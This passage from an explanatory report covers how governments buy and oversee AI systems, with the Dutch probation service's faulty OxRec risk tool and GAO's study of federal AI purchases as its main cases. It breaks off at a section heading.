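# Oversight of AI in government: why it comes after deployment, and how it could come earlier

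## How governments acquire AI and who reviews it

Government agencies use artificial intelligence (AI) to match travellers' faces at airports, identify damaged houses in aerial photographs, help detect seizures in veterans and process benefit claims. Agencies build some of these systems themselves, and private companies supply many of the others, usually through procurement, the process by which a government chooses a supplier and signs a contract. Oversight of government AI means checking whether these systems work, whether they treat people lawfully, and who can change or stop them if they don't. Many people share this work, from the official who signs the contract to the judge who hears a complaint years later, and how much each of them can still change depends mostly on when they review the system.

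### The scale of government use

US federal agencies have to publish an inventory of their AI uses every year. The newest combined inventory, for 2025, has 3,611 entries. GovExec's *Agencies report over 3,000 AI use cases in 2025* (2026) puts the increase from 2024 at 105%, while *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the think tank Brookings, puts it at 69%. Both figures are correct, but they use different totals for 2024. GovExec used the first count, which was 1,757. Several agencies had struggled to meet that year's deadline, and the trade news site FedScoop reported that the updated 2024 list has 2,133 entries. The increase from that total is 69%.

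Some of the growth reflects changed reporting. NASA's spokeswoman gave that as the reason the space agency went from 18 entries to 425, according to FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*. Without NASA, the government would still have added about 1,000 uses. Federal use had already more than doubled from 2023 to 2024, according to *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), Congress's auditor. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, a July 2025 report on generative AI, compared the inventories of 11 agencies across both years and found that the count rose from 571 to 1,110.

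The total includes planned, trial, working and retired uses; about 9% of the entries have already ended. It leaves out the Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies, though GAO's staff saw a classified list of more than 200 AI activities at Defense. It also gives little information about office chatbots. The Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets the rules on AI for federal agencies, lets them report twenty common kinds of use collectively, including drafting documents and writing code, under its *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025). An OMB official told a conference that more than three quarters of the large agencies had given a major chatbot to at least 10,000 employees.

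How much of this AI comes from companies is uncertain, since most 2025 entries lack details about who developed it. Among deployed uses with those details, Brookings found that contractors were involved in 72%. *AI in Action*, the government's summary of the 2024 inventory, attributes about half of all reported uses to in-house development, but that figure includes plans and trials. Agencies seem to build many prototypes themselves but rely on vendors, the companies that supply AI systems or services, for much of the AI in daily use.

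### Model, system and use

Suppose a federal agency that pays benefits wants software to rank incoming claims by risk of fraud, so that its investigators know which to check first. This example is hypothetical, but the rules that apply to it are real.

Suppose a company offers an agency a trained model that takes the details of a claim and returns a score. OMB's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), the main federal memorandum on AI use, defines a model as a component that uses computational, statistical or machine-learning techniques to produce outputs from inputs. The system is the working software around the model, including the link to the agency's records, the code that handles missing fields, and the screen that shows an investigator a ranked list of claimants. The use is what the agency does with that list. It might ask the claimants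 at the top for one more document, or freeze their payments until somebody has checked. These uses would affect claimants very differently, even if the model and system were identical.

Reviewers often fail to distinguish between the model, the software around it and the way staff use it, though a good result for one is little evidence about the others. The vendor may show that its model scores past cases accurately, while the software reads a blank income field as zero and ranks honest people as likelier frauds. Or the software may work as designed, but staff may treat a high rank as proof of fraud. FEMA, the US disaster agency, faced a similar problem with a model that judges storm and flood damage from aerial images. Its officials told GAO that they expected the model to be less accurate in regions unlike those in the training images, so using it in a new place could reduce its accuracy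 even if the model stayed the same.

The evidence is also split between the vendor, which usually holds the model's code and training data, and the agency, which knows far more about how the model is used. OMB lets an agency that can't see the code and data test the model by sending it queries and studying the answers. Federal rules mostly apply to the use. The inventory, for example, counts uses, so one model can appear in a harmless entry at one office and a risky one at another.

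### One system from need to retirement

The claims tool starts with a staffing problem, because the agency has more claims than its investigators can check. *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (Vought, 2025), issued by OMB's director, calls for the agency to bring together a team that may include procurement, privacy, civil rights, legal and technical staff. The team lists the risks and makes a first judgement on whether the use will be high-impact, the federal label for AI whose output is a principal basis for decisions with legal, material, binding or significant effects on rights or safety. That judgement is difficult for a ranking tool, because a person still decides every case but the ranking determines which cases are examined closely. OMB allows the label with or without human oversight of the decision. The Chief AI Officer, who runs the agency's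 AI governance, sets the process for making the judgement. All options are still open at this stage, including hiring more investigators and buying no software.

Some purchases skip this stage. The General Services Administration (GSA), which negotiates contracts that other federal agencies can use, once bought maintenance-tracking software that came with a chatbot. GSA officials told GAO that the vendor had offered the chatbot as an extra, without any defined requirement for one.

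The team next does market research, looking at what companies sell and, where practicable, asking for demonstrations in conditions close to the real ones. It then writes the solicitation, the formal request for offers. Vought wants agencies to state in the solicitation, when practicable, that a use is likely to be high-impact, and to list the documentation bidders will have to hand over. At this stage the agency can change a requirement by editing the document, and it does not yet owe any vendor money.

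The contracting officer, who has authority to enter into, administer and end contracts, decides whether the purchase goes through. Under *1.602-1 Authority* in the Federal Acquisition Regulation, the officer may not sign before making sure that every legal requirement, clearance and approval is in place. The officer can refuse to sign or hold out for better terms, such as the agency's right to test the tool on data the vendor has never seen. Once both sides have signed, the agency has to negotiate for anything it left out. A losing bidder can protest the award to GAO or the Court of Federal Claims, but the protest concerns whether the agency followed the rules of the competition, and no one in it represents the claimants.

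Agencies also have quicker ways to buy AI. They can order under a contract that GSA has already negotiated, as many do for commercial software. Some can also make "other transaction agreements", which mostly fall outside the Federal Acquisition Regulation. The Department of Defense made such agreements with four leading AI companies in July 2025, each with a ceiling of $200 million. According to GAO, these agreements offer more flexibility but risk reducing accountability and transparency.

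The claims tool now has a contract, but it may not run until it has an authorization to operate, which is a senior official's decision that its information security is good enough. That decision covers the system and its data, not whether the ranking is fair to claimants. If the agency has labelled the use high-impact, OMB also requires the agency to do testing and an impact assessment before deployment. The assessment is a structured written study of whom the tool may affect and how. A reviewer inside the agency who had no part in developing the tool must comment on it, and a named official must sign to accept the risk. Any of these people can still hold the tool back, at least on paper, but much depends on who they are. Langevin (2026) points out in *Who Governs Government AI?* that some Chief AI Officers are career officials with their own technical staff, while others do the job on top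 of an unrelated portfolio.

Then investigators start to work from the list, and the tool becomes a deployed system, one in regular use at the agency. Most of the contracts GAO examined bought AI as a service, so the vendor keeps providing the tool and the agency monitors the results as far as the contract allows. Monitoring can reveal model drift, a decline in reliability over time. Drift often happens because the cases have changed, such as when fraudsters change their methods or a new law changes who can claim. The Chief AI Officer can label the use high-impact at any time, and the agency must stop a high-impact use that does not meet OMB's minimum practices.

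OMB calls a change to an AI system a "significant modification" if it alters the AI's impact so much that earlier evaluations or documents become misleading, and the impact assessment must provide for a new review when that happens. A change of purpose can be enough even if the software stays the same, for example if an agency used to ask top-ranked claimants for a document and now freezes their payments. Whether the agency hears about a new version from the vendor in advance depends on the contract, since Vought tells agencies only to consider requiring notice. The contracting officer can also add new terms at renewal, because the 2025 buying rules cover any option to extend an older contract that the agency exercises from about October 2025 onwards.

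Eventually the agency stops using the system, perhaps because costs have risen or performance has dropped, and gets its data back under whatever terms it agreed to at the start. Later buyers may learn nothing from the experience. In January 2023, the Department of Veterans Affairs gave up SoKat, a tool that searched survey answers for signs of suicidal thinking, before it went into production, because officials found that it did not improve enough on what they already had to justify the cost. They told GAO that they had not documented the lessons, although the department had several other AI purchases for suicide prevention. An agency must list a retired use in the public inventory for one more year and may then drop it.

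### Reviewers who had no part in the purchase

Everyone described so far works for the agency or wants to sell to it. Four other reviewers can examine the claims tool, but they usually do so after it is already in use.

The inspector general is an independent auditor and investigator inside the agency who can recommend changes but does not run programmes. For example, in September 2026 the inspector general of the Small Business Administration (SBA) concluded that the agency needed an AI governance board, a strategy for generative AI and better classification of its high-impact uses, as reported in FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). OMB had given the larger agencies, including the SBA, until July 2025 to convene such a board.

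GAO does similar work across the whole government. It is the US supreme audit institution, meaning the country's independent national auditor; the Dutch equivalent is the Netherlands Court of Audit. GAO too can only make recommendations, and agencies are slow to act on them. It made 35 recommendations on federal AI requirements in December 2023, and agencies had carried out four of them by July 2025, according to its September 2025 report, *Artificial Intelligence*.

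Congress has more power over the claims tool than any auditor, because it can change the law or withhold the money. Its committees can examine AI within their jurisdictions, but they have many other responsibilities and are unlikely to look at a single contract for ranking software unless something has gone wrong.

Unlike the auditors, a court can order the agency to act, but only after someone the tool has already affected brings a case. For high-impact uses, OMB requires agencies to give people a timely human review and a chance to appeal, when appropriate. If neither helps, a claimant can sue over the stopped payments, and the judge may overturn the decision or find the whole practice unlawful.

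### Reactive oversight and earlier review

Reactive oversight is review that begins because a deployed system has caused harm, a complaint or a news report. Examples include the claimant's lawsuit and a hearing that a committee calls after a newspaper finds that families were wrongly accused. Earlier review must be finished before the agency signs a contract or puts a system into use, and the reviewer must be able to change or stop the contract or system. Even a thoughtful assessment of the claims tool, written by agency staff the week before launch, does not count as earlier review if nobody with the power to delay the launch has to read it.

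Congress requested GAO's 2026 study of AI purchases, and no single scandal prompted it. The study still came late for some of the systems it covered. The auditors worked from October 2024 to April 2026 and read contracts and agreements dating back to September 2018. By the time they published, agencies had retired three of the 13 systems in the sample, one of them before the audit began.

Brookings found that nearly 60% of the entries in the 2025 inventory that give a stage were in pilot or pre-deployment. A review could still come before full use in those cases, although an agency running a pilot may already have signed the contract.

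## Why problems are usually found after a system is in use

In April 2018 the three organisations that make up the Dutch probation service began using OxRec, a tool that estimates how likely a suspect or convicted person is to reoffend. The date comes from *OxRec (Oxford Risk of Recidivism Tool)*, an entry in the Dutch government's public Algorithm Register. Probation officers had to complete OxRec for everyone they assessed, and their reports went to prosecutors and judges. From the first day, the software swapped the formulas for prisoners and for people who were not in prison. Nobody seems to have noticed until government inspectors examined the code in 2025.

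### OxRec from 2018 to 2026

*Risicovol algoritmegebruik* ("Risky use of algorithms"), a report by the Dutch justice inspectorate (Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid), gives the fullest account of the case. Researchers at the University of Oxford developed OxRec in 2016 from the records of 37,100 people held in Swedish prisons between 2001 and 2009. In the Dutch version, a probation officer answers 13 questions on matters such as age, previous violence, drug use, income and neighbourhood. Each answer can raise or lower a score. For violent reoffending, drug misuse adds 0.4117 and being a woman subtracts 1.364. The developers estimated these weights with Cox regression, which multiplies a baseline rate of reoffending by e (about 2.718) raised to the power of the score, so a weight of 0.4117 raises the rate by about half. The software converts the result into a percentage chance of reoffending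 within one or two years, and then into a category. For reoffending of any kind, low means under 30%, medium means 30% to 49%, and high means 50% or more.

Before the launch, the probation service asked the developers to test the model on data about 15,401 Dutch people from 2011 and 2012. It predicted far too much reoffending, so the developers scaled everyone's result down by the same factor and kept the Swedish weights. The Dutch version was also worse than the Swedish model at telling reoffenders from others. Given a random reoffender and a random non-reoffender, it scored the reoffender higher 68% of the time, compared with about 75% for the Swedish model and 50% for random guessing.

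The Dutch version also left out two of the original questions. There were no Dutch data on severe mental illness, such as psychosis, so the software treats everybody as free of it. The service removed the question about migration background to avoid discrimination. Instead, the software adds 30.75% of the weight for migrants to every person's score, because that was the share of the Swedish prisoners who had a migration background.

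In 2020 the law professor Gijs van Dijck argued in a Dutch law journal that OxRec's neighbourhood question could let ethnicity indirectly affect the score, since some neighbourhoods have many residents with a migration background. The probation service replied that OxRec did not ask about ethnicity, and the minister responsible gave parliament a similar answer (Dekker, 2020). The inspectors found that the service took no steps over the next five years to prevent, measure or reduce possible discrimination. Anyone could look up the questions Van Dijck criticised, but the swapped formulas were in the probation service's own software and could not be found by reading the published model.

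The inspectorate began supervising algorithms in 2025, and the probation service was its first case. Its inspectors compared the program code, the version history and the design documents with the published model, and found two mistakes besides the swap. The weight for drug misuse in the general formula was 0.512 instead of 0.571, which lowered the estimated rate of reoffending for drug users by about 6%. The software also treated people who had spent less than six months in prison as if they had not been in prison at all. For that group the swap cancelled out this mistake, so fixing only the swap would have made the software start using the wrong formula for them. All three mistakes had been in the software since 2018.

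The inspectors told the service's board about their first findings in July 2025. The service corrected the swap that autumn and stopped using OxRec on 12 February 2026, the day the report came out, according to the justice ministry's letter to parliament (Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid, *Beleidsreactie onderzoek Inspectie JenV naar gebruik van algoritmes bij de reclassering*, 2026). The ministry calls this a pause, and the service wants to resume using the tool after making the improvements.

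### The arithmetic of delay

A rough count of the assessments that went wrong needs only three numbers:

affected assessments = assessments per year × error rate × years undetected

The probation service used OxRec a little over 43,500 times a year in 2023 and 2024. Public accounts of its error rate differ. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid's press release, *Risky use of algorithms by probation services* (2026), puts it at approximately a quarter, while DutchNews.nl's *Probation service used error-ridden algorithms to assess risks* (2026) puts it at 20%. In the full report, the general risk category is wrong in 21% of cases (too low in 14.4% and too high in 6.7%), and the category for violent reoffending is wrong in about 6%. Counting every case with at least one wrong category might give about a quarter, but 21% is the better figure to use because the inspectors explain how they calculated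 it.

At 43,500 assessments a year, with 21% in the wrong category, the total number of wrong assessments from April 2018 to July 2025 comes to roughly 66,000. Finding every error after one year would have limited the number to about 9,100. Each week of delay added around 175. Using the press release's rounder figures of 44,000 uses a year and a quarter wrong, the total up to the pause in February 2026 is about 86,000, compared with 11,000 after one year.

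These totals assume that the service used OxRec equally often every year, and they rely heavily on a simulation. The inspectors calculated the risk for every possible combination of answers, more than 2.9 million, rather than for real cases. They did this twice, once with the published model and once the way the probation service did it. The simulation gives every combination equal weight, though probation officers surely see more unemployed single men of 30 than married 18-year-olds with high incomes. The true share of wrong categories could therefore be well above or below 21%.

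For the same reason, it is uncertain whether OxRec mostly underestimated or overestimated risk in practice. It underestimated general risk in 75% of the combinations, and the inspectors concluded that it mostly underestimated risk. But the swap lowered the estimates for prisoners and raised them for everyone else, so the balance depends on how many people in each group the service assessed.

The inspectors treated the complete Oxford model as correct, including its question about migration background. The service had left that question out because the Dutch constitution forbids that kind of distinction. Some of the 21% therefore comes from a deliberate choice, and fixing all the bugs in 2019 would not have removed that part. The totals are best read as orders of magnitude.

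A wrong estimate did not necessarily lead to a wrong court decision. Every percentage OxRec produced was off by some amount, but a person given a 35% risk who should have had 37% was still rated "medium". The officer then made a separate judgement, and the judge weighed the officer's advice along with everything else in the case. The Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid told parliament that nobody can now establish whether the errors changed any advice, because nobody can reconstruct what an officer would have thought without them. DutchNews.nl reported that Jessica Westerik, the director of one of the three organisations, told Dutch television she could not rule out early releases or longer sentences but considered them very unlikely.

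### The Collingridge dilemma

David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, gave a well-known explanation for late discovery in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980). When a technology is new, he argued, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its effects to see what needs changing. By the time the effects are clear, firms, laws and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive. One of his examples is an early British royal commission on the motor car, which worried most about the dust that cars threw up from untarred roads. Collingridge wanted decision-makers to expect mistakes, look for them, and prefer options they could correct cheaply later, because he did not think better forecasting would solve the problem.

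Testers could have found the swapped formulas without predicting how OxRec would affect Dutch society, so the point about foresight does not explain why they were missed. A tester could have invented two people who differed only in whether they were in prison, worked out their risks by hand from the published formulas, and compared the results with OxRec's output. Even one such pair would probably have exposed the swap before launch. The Inspectie Justitie en Veiligheid found that the service did not have enough software tests to detect the mistakes.

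The other half of the dilemma fits this case much better. The inspectors thought it logical to pause OxRec if the service could not repair it quickly, but the service told them that a pause would seriously harm its operations. About seven months passed between the first warning and the pause. When a member of parliament asked why it had taken so long, Claudia van Bruggen, the state secretary for justice, replied in *Antwoorden Kamervragen over het gebruik van foutieve algoritmes bij de reclassering* (2026) that many officers used the tool daily and needed new working arrangements first. She added that there had not seemed to be a responsible way to pause it earlier. At the usual rate, officers would have used OxRec about 25,000 times in those seven months, though the swap had been repaired for some of those uses.

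OxRec was easier to correct than to switch off. The service repaired the swap months before the pause. During the pause, officers went back to an existing method, using their own structured judgement and having a colleague check the advice. The service seems to have depended on OxRec mostly out of routine, because the tool was a compulsory step in the officers' software and its result went into the report automatically. OxRec is a very small technology compared with Collingridge's examples, but it still became hard to stop within eight years.

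### Police patrols and fire alarms

The political scientists Mathew McCubbins and Thomas Schwartz offered another explanation in *Congressional Oversight Overlooked* (1984). They argued that the US Congress did supervise federal agencies, but in a way its critics had overlooked. Scholars at the time often complained that Congress neglected this duty.

They compared routine inspection to a police patrol. Legislators pick some of an agency's activities on their own initiative and look for violations, for example by holding hearings or reading documents. The alternative is a system of fire alarms, in which the legislature creates rules and procedures that let citizens and interest groups examine an agency's decisions, complain about them, and seek a remedy from the agency, the courts or Congress. Legislators have good reasons to prefer alarms. On patrol, they spend much of their time on activities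 with nothing wrong, and because they check only a sample, they miss many violations that voters care about. With alarms, other people do most of the searching, and a legislator who responds can take credit for helping somebody with a real grievance.

This is a reasonable argument, and it applies to AI too. No parliament could read the code of every tool its government uses. But an alarm only works if somebody notices the harm, can connect it to its cause, and wants to complain. With OxRec, it is hard to find such a person. If the software underestimated a suspect's risk, the suspect had no reason to object. Victims of later offences might have objected, but they would have had no way to link an offence to a wrong percentage in an old probation report.

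People whose risk was overestimated had a reason to complain and could see their percentage, but they had no sign that it was wrong. The average overestimate was 6.2 percentage points, and a suspect who reads 42% can't tell that it should have been 36%. The inspectors found OxRec estimates in 97 published court rulings. Defence lawyers could in principle have calculated the right figures, since the formulas were public, but apparently none did. The inspectorate credited the service with being open about its use of algorithms, but this openness did not lead anyone to check the calculations.

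Probation officers were better placed than anyone to notice strange results, but they had little information to judge them by. Their software did not show how much each answer counted, and they often do not learn whether the people they assess reoffend. Their training also discouraged doubt. In a podcast for staff, they were told that their own judgement was about as reliable as tossing a coin. In 2023 and 2024 their final judgement agreed with OxRec in 78% of cases, although nobody knows how often they would have reached the same view without it.

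Van Dijck's article was a fire alarm about possible discrimination, so even a thorough response might have left the swap in place unless somebody had recalculated individual scores. A police patrol eventually found the swap, when inspectors who had chosen the probation service themselves asked for the code. Earlier alarms had helped bring about that patrol. The inspectorate cited the childcare benefits scandal, in which the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters, as one reason for supervising algorithms, and Van Dijck's concerns helped put OxRec on its list. The two kinds of oversight can work together, but when nobody outside the agency can see a mistake, somebody has to look for it without waiting for a complaint.

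### Who would want to find the error

Nobody in the probation service had the job of looking for such mistakes. The inspectors found that no single person or committee was responsible for using and maintaining the algorithms, that knowledge about them was scattered across the three organisations, and that advice on them was ad hoc.

There was also little to gain from checking, because an agency that finds a fault in its old software may have to tell the courts that years of its estimates were wrong. A week before the findings were published, the Ministerie van Justitie en Veiligheid's *Beslisnota beleidsreactie rapport Risicovol algoritmegebruik* (2026), an internal note for the state secretary, warned that they would probably attract political attention, because probation advice affects decisions such as whether to hold a suspect before trial. The note shows that officials were thinking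 about the consequences of admitting the error, but such warnings are normal in a ministry, and it is not evidence that anyone delayed the pause or hid the fault to avoid embarrassment.

The service's public statements were more confident than its position justified. Its entry in the Algorithm Register was last changed on 15 December 2025, five months after the inspectors raised the faults, but it describes OxRec as scientifically based and does not mention them. In 2020 the service defended the neighbourhood question partly by arguing that the question changed the estimates by only 0 to 2% on average. If the effect is that small, the question adds little accuracy, which is a good reason to drop it.

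### Errors that only use reveals

Most of OxRec's known problems could have been found before April 2018. Checking the swap and the drug weight required only the published formulas. The service knew that the question about severe mental illness was missing. The validation had shown that the model predicted less well in the Netherlands, and that Dutch officers would define 11 of the 13 variables differently from the Swedish researchers. In Sweden, for instance, having a job meant at least four hours of paid work a month, while the Dutch version also counts volunteering and looking after children. The service accepted these risks, perhaps without understanding them well. An independent reviewer could have asked it to estimate new weights from Dutch data before using the tool.

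The developers could also have tested the neighbourhood question by running the model on the Dutch data with and without neighbourhood and income, to see how much accuracy those two variables added. The inspectors found that nobody had done this. The comparison would not have settled whether the questions are lawful, because that also depends on whether the benefit outweighs the harm, but it would have given the service an answer for Van Dijck.

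Other problems can be found only partly, or not at all, before a tool is in use. For example, it is hard to predict how people will behave once they have used a tool for years. The inspectors interviewed five officers and learned that OxRec could count as much as an officer's own estimate and sometimes settled doubtful cases. The software asked for the officer's final judgement immediately after showing the result, which may have moved that judgement closer to OxRec's percentage. A reviewer could have noticed the order of the screens before launch, but could not have known how much officers would come to rely on the percentage.

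Model drift is another problem of this kind. By 2025 the Swedish data were 16 to 24 years old, and no test in 2018 could have shown whether the weights would still suit the people Dutch officers were assessing seven years later.

Even after a system is in use, somebody has to collect the outcomes and compare them with the predictions to find errors like these. OxRec predicts two years ahead, so nobody could have fully checked its estimates from April 2018 before April 2020. From then on the service could have used its own records to test the model and estimate new weights, but it did not. According to the register entry from December 2025, a new validation on Dutch data is under way.

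## What buyers learn before signing, and which systems skip the review

An agency has the most influence over a vendor before it signs a contract, because the vendor still wants the business, but that is also when the agency knows least about the product. A careful buyer therefore writes down what it needs, asks vendors for evidence, tests their products, and settles the price and the rights to data before signing. But a lot of government AI arrives as a new feature, an order under an existing contract, or a free account, and may go through none of these steps.

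GAO's 2026 study of 13 AI purchases at four agencies describes the checks in some detail. Its auditors read 44 contracts and agreements and interviewed officials at the four agencies (Defense, Homeland Security, Veterans Affairs and GSA) and at the Department of Commerce. They identified six areas of difficulty: finding technical experts, protecting data and intellectual property, slow procurement, defining requirements and contract terms, testing, and price. All five agencies reported all six problems, partly because the auditors kept the problems that most of the agencies had mentioned, grouped them, and then confirmed each group with all five. The auditors picked the 13 purchases for variety, so the study can't show how often a purchase goes wrong.

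### Requirements and tests

The hypothetical agency that wants software to rank benefit claims by risk of fraud first has to describe what it wants in terms that somebody can check, and "accurate, with human oversight" is too vague. *Human-AI Interaction Requirements in Public Sector Procurements* (Abbasi, Mikkonen and colleagues, 2026) proposes turning each principle into a requirement and each requirement into a contract clause. Human oversight might become a requirement that an official can override every recommendation, and then a clause obliging the vendor to provide an override button and log both the recommendation and the final decision. The buyer can make the feature compulsory, use it to score competing bids, or have staff try it on realistic cases before accepting the system.

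Abbasi and colleagues have not tried this on a real purchase. Still, when the buyer does not specify these details, the vendor's designers decide them. In the Dutch probation case, such a requirement could have made officers record their own judgement before they saw OxRec's percentage.

GAO's clearest example of missing requirements is Maven, a military programme that uses AI to pick out possible targets in images for people to assess. The Department of Defense first funded it without well-defined requirements because it wanted the capability as quickly as possible. Officials then found that they could not hold vendors to weekly deliverables, because the contracts had not properly defined them. They are now adding performance measures before they award follow-on contracts.

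Vought encourages agencies to specify results and leave the method to the vendor. The claims agency could require that a certain share of the top 1,000 claims on a list turn out to be fraudulent, without saying what kind of model should produce the list. The agency could then test products against that requirement. Vought says agencies must test the products on offer "to the greatest extent practicable" before choosing one, so an agency with little time or expertise can do very little testing and still comply.

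There is also no standard test to use. Officials at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, told GAO that well-defined, universal AI tests do not exist yet because AI services are too varied and complex. A vendor's own headline figure is a poor substitute. Suppose the claims agency receives 10,000 claims, of which 200 are fraudulent, and a vendor offers a tool that is right about 90% of the fraudulent claims and 90% of the honest ones. The tool will catch 180 frauds and also flag 980 honest people:

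share of flagged people who are honest = 980 / (180 + 980) ≈ 84%

A tool that never flagged anybody would be right about 98% of these claims. To interpret "90% accurate", the agency has to know what the vendor measured and on which cases. Better still, the agency can run the tool on its own old claims, whose outcomes it knows and the vendor does not.

Testing is easier when many agencies want the same thing. GSA runs USAi, a platform that gives federal agencies access to chatbots from several companies, and GSA runs the same tests on the leading models over time. Its officials told GAO that they need the results to judge whether a new version is worth the price, which is often much higher. The claims agency would probably have to design its own test.

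### Price and data rights

The Army asked for proposals for AI to improve targeting in a new infantry combat vehicle, the XM-30. Some proposals priced the licence at around $300,000 per vehicle per year. According to GAO, one such proposal would have cost more than $500 million a year in licence fees, on top of the price of the vehicles. The Army rejected it and is looking for a cheaper licensing model.

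Other costs are harder to see in advance. Staff on Project Linchpin, an Army programme that builds shared AI infrastructure, said government buyers often count the cost of training a model but overlook the cost of the computing needed to run it for years. An agency can then end up with a tool it can't afford to keep. GSA chose to pay for USAi by usage instead of buying a licence for everyone, because it expected most employees to use the chatbots lightly.

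Data rights get less attention than price, but they can determine how useful a system is. FEMA did not obtain certain rights when it bought its tool for spotting storm damage in aerial photographs. Its officials told GAO that as a result they could not share the tool's output with other federal and state partners, who also need to know which houses are damaged. Maven's staff held a two-day meeting of lawyers, programme managers and contracting officers to work out which rights they needed, and still wanted more training afterwards.

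The claims agency would also have to settle whether it can take its data to another vendor later, and whether the first vendor may train AI on claimants' records. Vought requires contracts to permanently bar vendors from using an agency's non-public data to train AI for the general market, unless the agency explicitly agrees.

### Who can judge the answers

Even buyers who ask the right questions may not understand the answers. At the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), officials buying AI to help process benefit claims told GAO that they struggled to write good criteria for choosing a vendor because they had too little technical expertise. Staff at the federal cybersecurity agency said a shortage of data scientists and security experts had delayed parts of their purchase.

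Local governments have the same problem. Johnson, Silva and colleagues (2024), in *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI*, interviewed 19 employees of seven US cities who worked on buying or governing technology. One privacy specialist said her department asked vendors for their R-squared, a measure of how closely a model's predictions fit the data, without knowing what value would be good enough. Another city bought a chatbot without discussing with the vendor the risk that it would give residents wrong answers. Vendors tested their products on their own private data, so cities could not compare their results. Sales representatives' demonstrations also had a lot of influence on what cities understood about AI.

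The cities' usual software reviews did not help much. Their IT staff typically checked security, ease of use and whether a product would work with existing systems, and assumed that the software worked as programmed. For a predictive model, the buyer also has to ask whether the predictions are any good and whether they will hold for the people of that city.

Agencies could make up for some of the missing expertise by learning from each other. But GAO found that none of the four agencies whose purchases it studied required staff to record what they had learned from buying AI. Examples include the VA's abandoned tool SoKat and FEMA's damage-assessment model. FEMA's staff told the vendor that the model had trouble distinguishing types of dwelling, but they did not document the problem. FEMA then kept the vendor for another 12 months, and colleagues elsewhere in the country could use the same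 contract without learning about the weakness.

OMB had already told GSA to build an online repository where agencies could share contract language and advice, but it will be of limited use if agencies have nothing to put in it. Officials at every agency in the study said they had to figure out how to buy AI on their own. GAO recommended that the four agencies change their policies so that staff collect lessons systematically, and all four agreed. The Department of Homeland Security planned to update its guidance by July 2026.

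### What vendors disclose on a standard form

When buyers can't examine a product themselves, they depend on what the vendor tells them. The GovAI Coalition, a network of more than 600 US public bodies, mostly state and local, has tried to standardise these disclosures with an AI FactSheet. The form has 23 open-ended questions on topics including the system's purpose, training data and performance, and more than 300 public organisations use it.

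Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026), in *Disclosure or Marketing?*, examined 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from government. Two researchers scored the answers from 1 to 3 using a rubric published by the Center for Democracy & Technology, a US advocacy group. Vendors did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting the top score. On training data, 22 got the lowest score and ten got the middle score. One vendor wrote only that its model was trained on "tens of thousands of images".

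The forms were no more informative about performance. Twenty-one of the 39 gave no results, though 18 of those mentioned a way of measuring performance. Vendors that reported a figure usually said little about the data behind it, and none had used a public dataset. A typical claim was 90% accuracy in internal testing, which has the same problem as the fraud tool's 90%. Another vendor reported that its product cut report-writing time by 70 to 90%, which is useful for a buyer to know but doesn't show whether the reports are correct.

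Vendors gave several reasons for saying so little. The coalition publishes many of the forms, and vendors expect that anything they write to a government may become public under freedom-of-information laws, where competitors can read it. One said that its methods were its competitive advantage and that it would not put them on the form. Others had built their product on a larger company's model, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, and knew little about how that company had trained it. Some saw the form as advertising. Buyers were partly responsible too. One city finance specialist said she did not care how the AI worked as long as it solved the problem.

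Kuehnert and colleagues still think the forms are worth keeping as a way to start a conversation. A buyer can use a vague answer to work out what to ask next. One vendor, for example, wrote that it dealt with bias through mandatory human review. A buyer could then ask who does the reviewing and what they look for. A city privacy specialist described a vendor that gave imperfect but useful answers because it trusted the city not to use the answers against it. The researchers recommend combining the forms with independent audits, trials and tests, and advise the coalition not to certify products based on FactSheets alone.

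This seems sensible, but the evidence for it is weaker than the evidence for the gaps. It comes from interviews, and nobody has compared purchases that began with a FactSheet with purchases that did not. The 39 forms may also make the market look better than it is, because they come from vendors that agreed to fill one in. In the cities that Johnson and colleagues studied, vendors often refused to complete the form or to answer similar questions in a bid, saying the information was proprietary.

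A conversation also helps more if the buyer can refuse to buy. One of the seven cities had made an AI review compulsory, and when a vendor there called basic facts about its model's performance proprietary, the director in charge rejected the product. In other cities the people reviewing AI couldn't reject products, and many purchases went ahead even though the vendor had not met the city's standards.

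### Features added to existing software

All of these checks depend on an agency setting out to buy an AI system, but agencies often get AI without doing so. The chatbot that came with GSA's maintenance software is a small example. GAO points out that agencies can get new capabilities faster this way, but that a contract without AI terms leaves them more exposed to unexpected costs and model drift.

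Sometimes an AI feature arrives in an update, years after the purchase. Six of the 19 city employees interviewed by Johnson and colleagues had struggled to switch off new AI features in office or business software that their city depended on. One city stopped paying for Zoom because it was uncomfortable with the AI notetaker. It had other ways to hold meetings, but a city can't so easily drop the software that runs its email or payroll.

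The federal buying rules in Vought's memorandum deliberately exclude common commercial products with AI embedded in them. An agency decides whether a product qualifies for this exemption by considering whether it is widely available to the public and whether it has substantial purposes other than AI. A word processor that corrects spelling would normally be exempt, but one that an agency uses mainly for its AI probably would not be.

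The exemption makes sense, because fully reviewing every spellchecker would waste a lot of time. But whether a product qualifies depends on how staff use it, and that can change without a new purchase. If caseworkers begin using their word processor to summarise claimants' files, the agency is using AI in a new way that no contracting officer has had a reason to review.

A newer rule covers some of these products. Will (2026) reported in *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts* that in late September 2026 GSA issued a contract clause on large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, that expressly includes document and productivity tools. The law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026) that the clause applies when the language model is a material feature of the product and handles government data. The clause also overrides the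 standard terms that a user accepts by clicking a button. For existing contracts, the contracting officer decides whether to add it. The clause's main purpose is to protect government data, so an agency could include it in every contract and still not know whether a product works.

### Orders under existing contracts

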